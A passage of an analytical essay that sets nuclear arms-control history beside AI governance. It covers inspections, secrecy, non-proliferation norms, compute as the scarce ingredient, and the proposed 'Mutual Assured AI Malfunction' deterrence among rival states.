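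They also note that under almost any arms control agreement, inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may expose the other to attack. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, said at the time that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its scientific progress, and that the plan required it to show both at once. AI poses a similar problem, because an inspector who can see enough of a rival's model to judge it may also learn how to copy it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI systems as inspectors, which could examine the code on site and report only whether it broke the rules. They call the idea speculative, and both governments would have to trust the inspecting system.

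The strongest lesson in Zaidi and Dafoe's study concerns secrecy inside a government. Groves controlled the information about the bomb, so he could dismiss opponents as ignorant. Vannevar Bush, James Conant and Szilard thought the American monopoly would be short, but security rules kept them from arguing their case properly, and Truman came to believe, as Groves did, that it would be long. Even military planners lacked basic facts. A January 1946 plan for attacking 17 Soviet cities called for 196 atomic bombs, half of them in reserve, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year.

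When AI companies and governments restrict what their own staff may know, they can keep a method from rivals but also hide mistakes from the people best placed to correct them. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that even developers do not fully understand how their models work, and that secrecy would leave fewer people able to notice when a model had gone wrong. It quotes Alex Wellerstein's warning that once such controls come in, "they don't go away fast".

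Other writers have drawn simpler lessons from the plan. *Cold War to Code War*, from the campaign group ControlAI, takes the plan's failure as a sign that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when they would benefit, and offers the later American–Soviet talks on long-range missiles as a more hopeful model. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) suggests that partial, targeted enforcement may be more feasible than a single powerful monopoly. The later record supports this preference for modest steps, since the test ban of 1963 and the missile agreement of 1972 both succeeded. Both limited things that other countries could observe from outside. Negotiators on AI would have to find something they could count in a similar way, and large data centres are the most obvious candidate.

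### Non-proliferation as a model

Robichaud is more hopeful than most of these writers because he starts from how few countries have the bomb. In Asterisk, he draws three conclusions for AI. Weak early rules can become stronger, as the non-proliferation system did after India's test and the discoveries in Iraq. Regulators should look for the scarce ingredient, which for AI is probably computing power. Norms also matter, because most governments that could have built a bomb chose not to.

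The first conclusion is consistent with nuclear history, but AI may be developing too fast for it to apply. By his own account, the nuclear rules took about three decades to become strong and would not have done so without alarming events. Open models now catch up with the leading models in months, so AI regulators may have to act before such an event or soon after it.

Norms are a harder problem. Governments that gave up the bomb lost little, because they could still have nuclear electricity and many had an ally to protect them. A country that gave up advanced AI might also give up medical discoveries and economic growth. Robichaud accepts this and hopes for narrower norms against deploying systems that people could easily misuse or that might escape human control. He also notes that the nuclear taboo developed after people saw what happened in Hiroshima and Nagasaki. A taboo on some uses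 of AI might have to form without such an example.

He doubts that an agency like the IAEA would work for AI as it stands. Nuclear inspectors know which activities can lead to a bomb and what a safe reactor looks like. When he wrote, experts had not agreed on the equivalents for AI, and many of them feared civilian systems as much as military ones. The IAEA's task is to keep peaceful nuclear material out of weapons, and a similar task for AI would not cover the danger from civilian systems.

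Non-proliferation was also much better at limiting the number of countries with nuclear weapons than the number of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union still had about 57,000 between them when the Cold War ended. This is a serious gap in the model for anyone who mainly fears what the leading AI developers will build. Rules that stopped everyone else from catching up would leave those developers free to continue, and might make their lead more secure.

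### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues believe that the leading powers already deter one another from trying to gain control of the world through AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction and model it on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither superpower could attack without suffering a devastating reply. In their view, if one country made the attempt, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. The rivals could begin with spying and hidden tampering, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think governments should make this situation safer by agreeing which projects are threatening, allowing inspections and building data centres far from cities.

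They use the idea to oppose a Manhattan Project for AI, which the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to Congress, has recommended. They argue that China would see such a project from space and act before it was finished. The original project avoided this danger because Germany knew almost nothing about it and could not have reached it. Stalin did know about it and chose to copy it. He was an ally at the time, so his choice is weak evidence of how a rival would behave now, but it shows that a government that discovers such a project has options besides sabotage.

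Governments have often attacked nuclear programmes, but mostly those of weaker countries. They have used air raids and Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention that American officials considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell proposed attacking the Soviet Union before it grew too strong. The United States did neither, even when it had far more nuclear weapons than either country. An attack on a great power's data centres would carry some of the same risk of war, and a government might well accept a disadvantage in AI instead.

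A second weakness is timing. Under mutual assured destruction, a government has to respond only after an attack, which is hard to mistake, but under the AI version it has to act beforehand, based on its own estimate of a rival's progress. American analysts expected the first Soviet bomb years later than it came, and then believed in hundreds of Soviet missiles that did not exist. Underestimating a rival's AI project would make a government act too late, and overestimating it would make the government attack a project that posed no threat. Inspections would reduce both risks, but they would require the cooperation that sabotage is supposed to make unnecessary.

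Sabotage can also make a programme harder to monitor, as the attacks on Iraq and Iran did. Hendrycks and colleagues reply that hiding a large AI project underground would take years and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and that cyberattacks and insiders could still reach it. That may be true while training needs very large data centres. If training comes to need less computation, as Barak expects, a government that had been attacked once could spread its next project across smaller sites.
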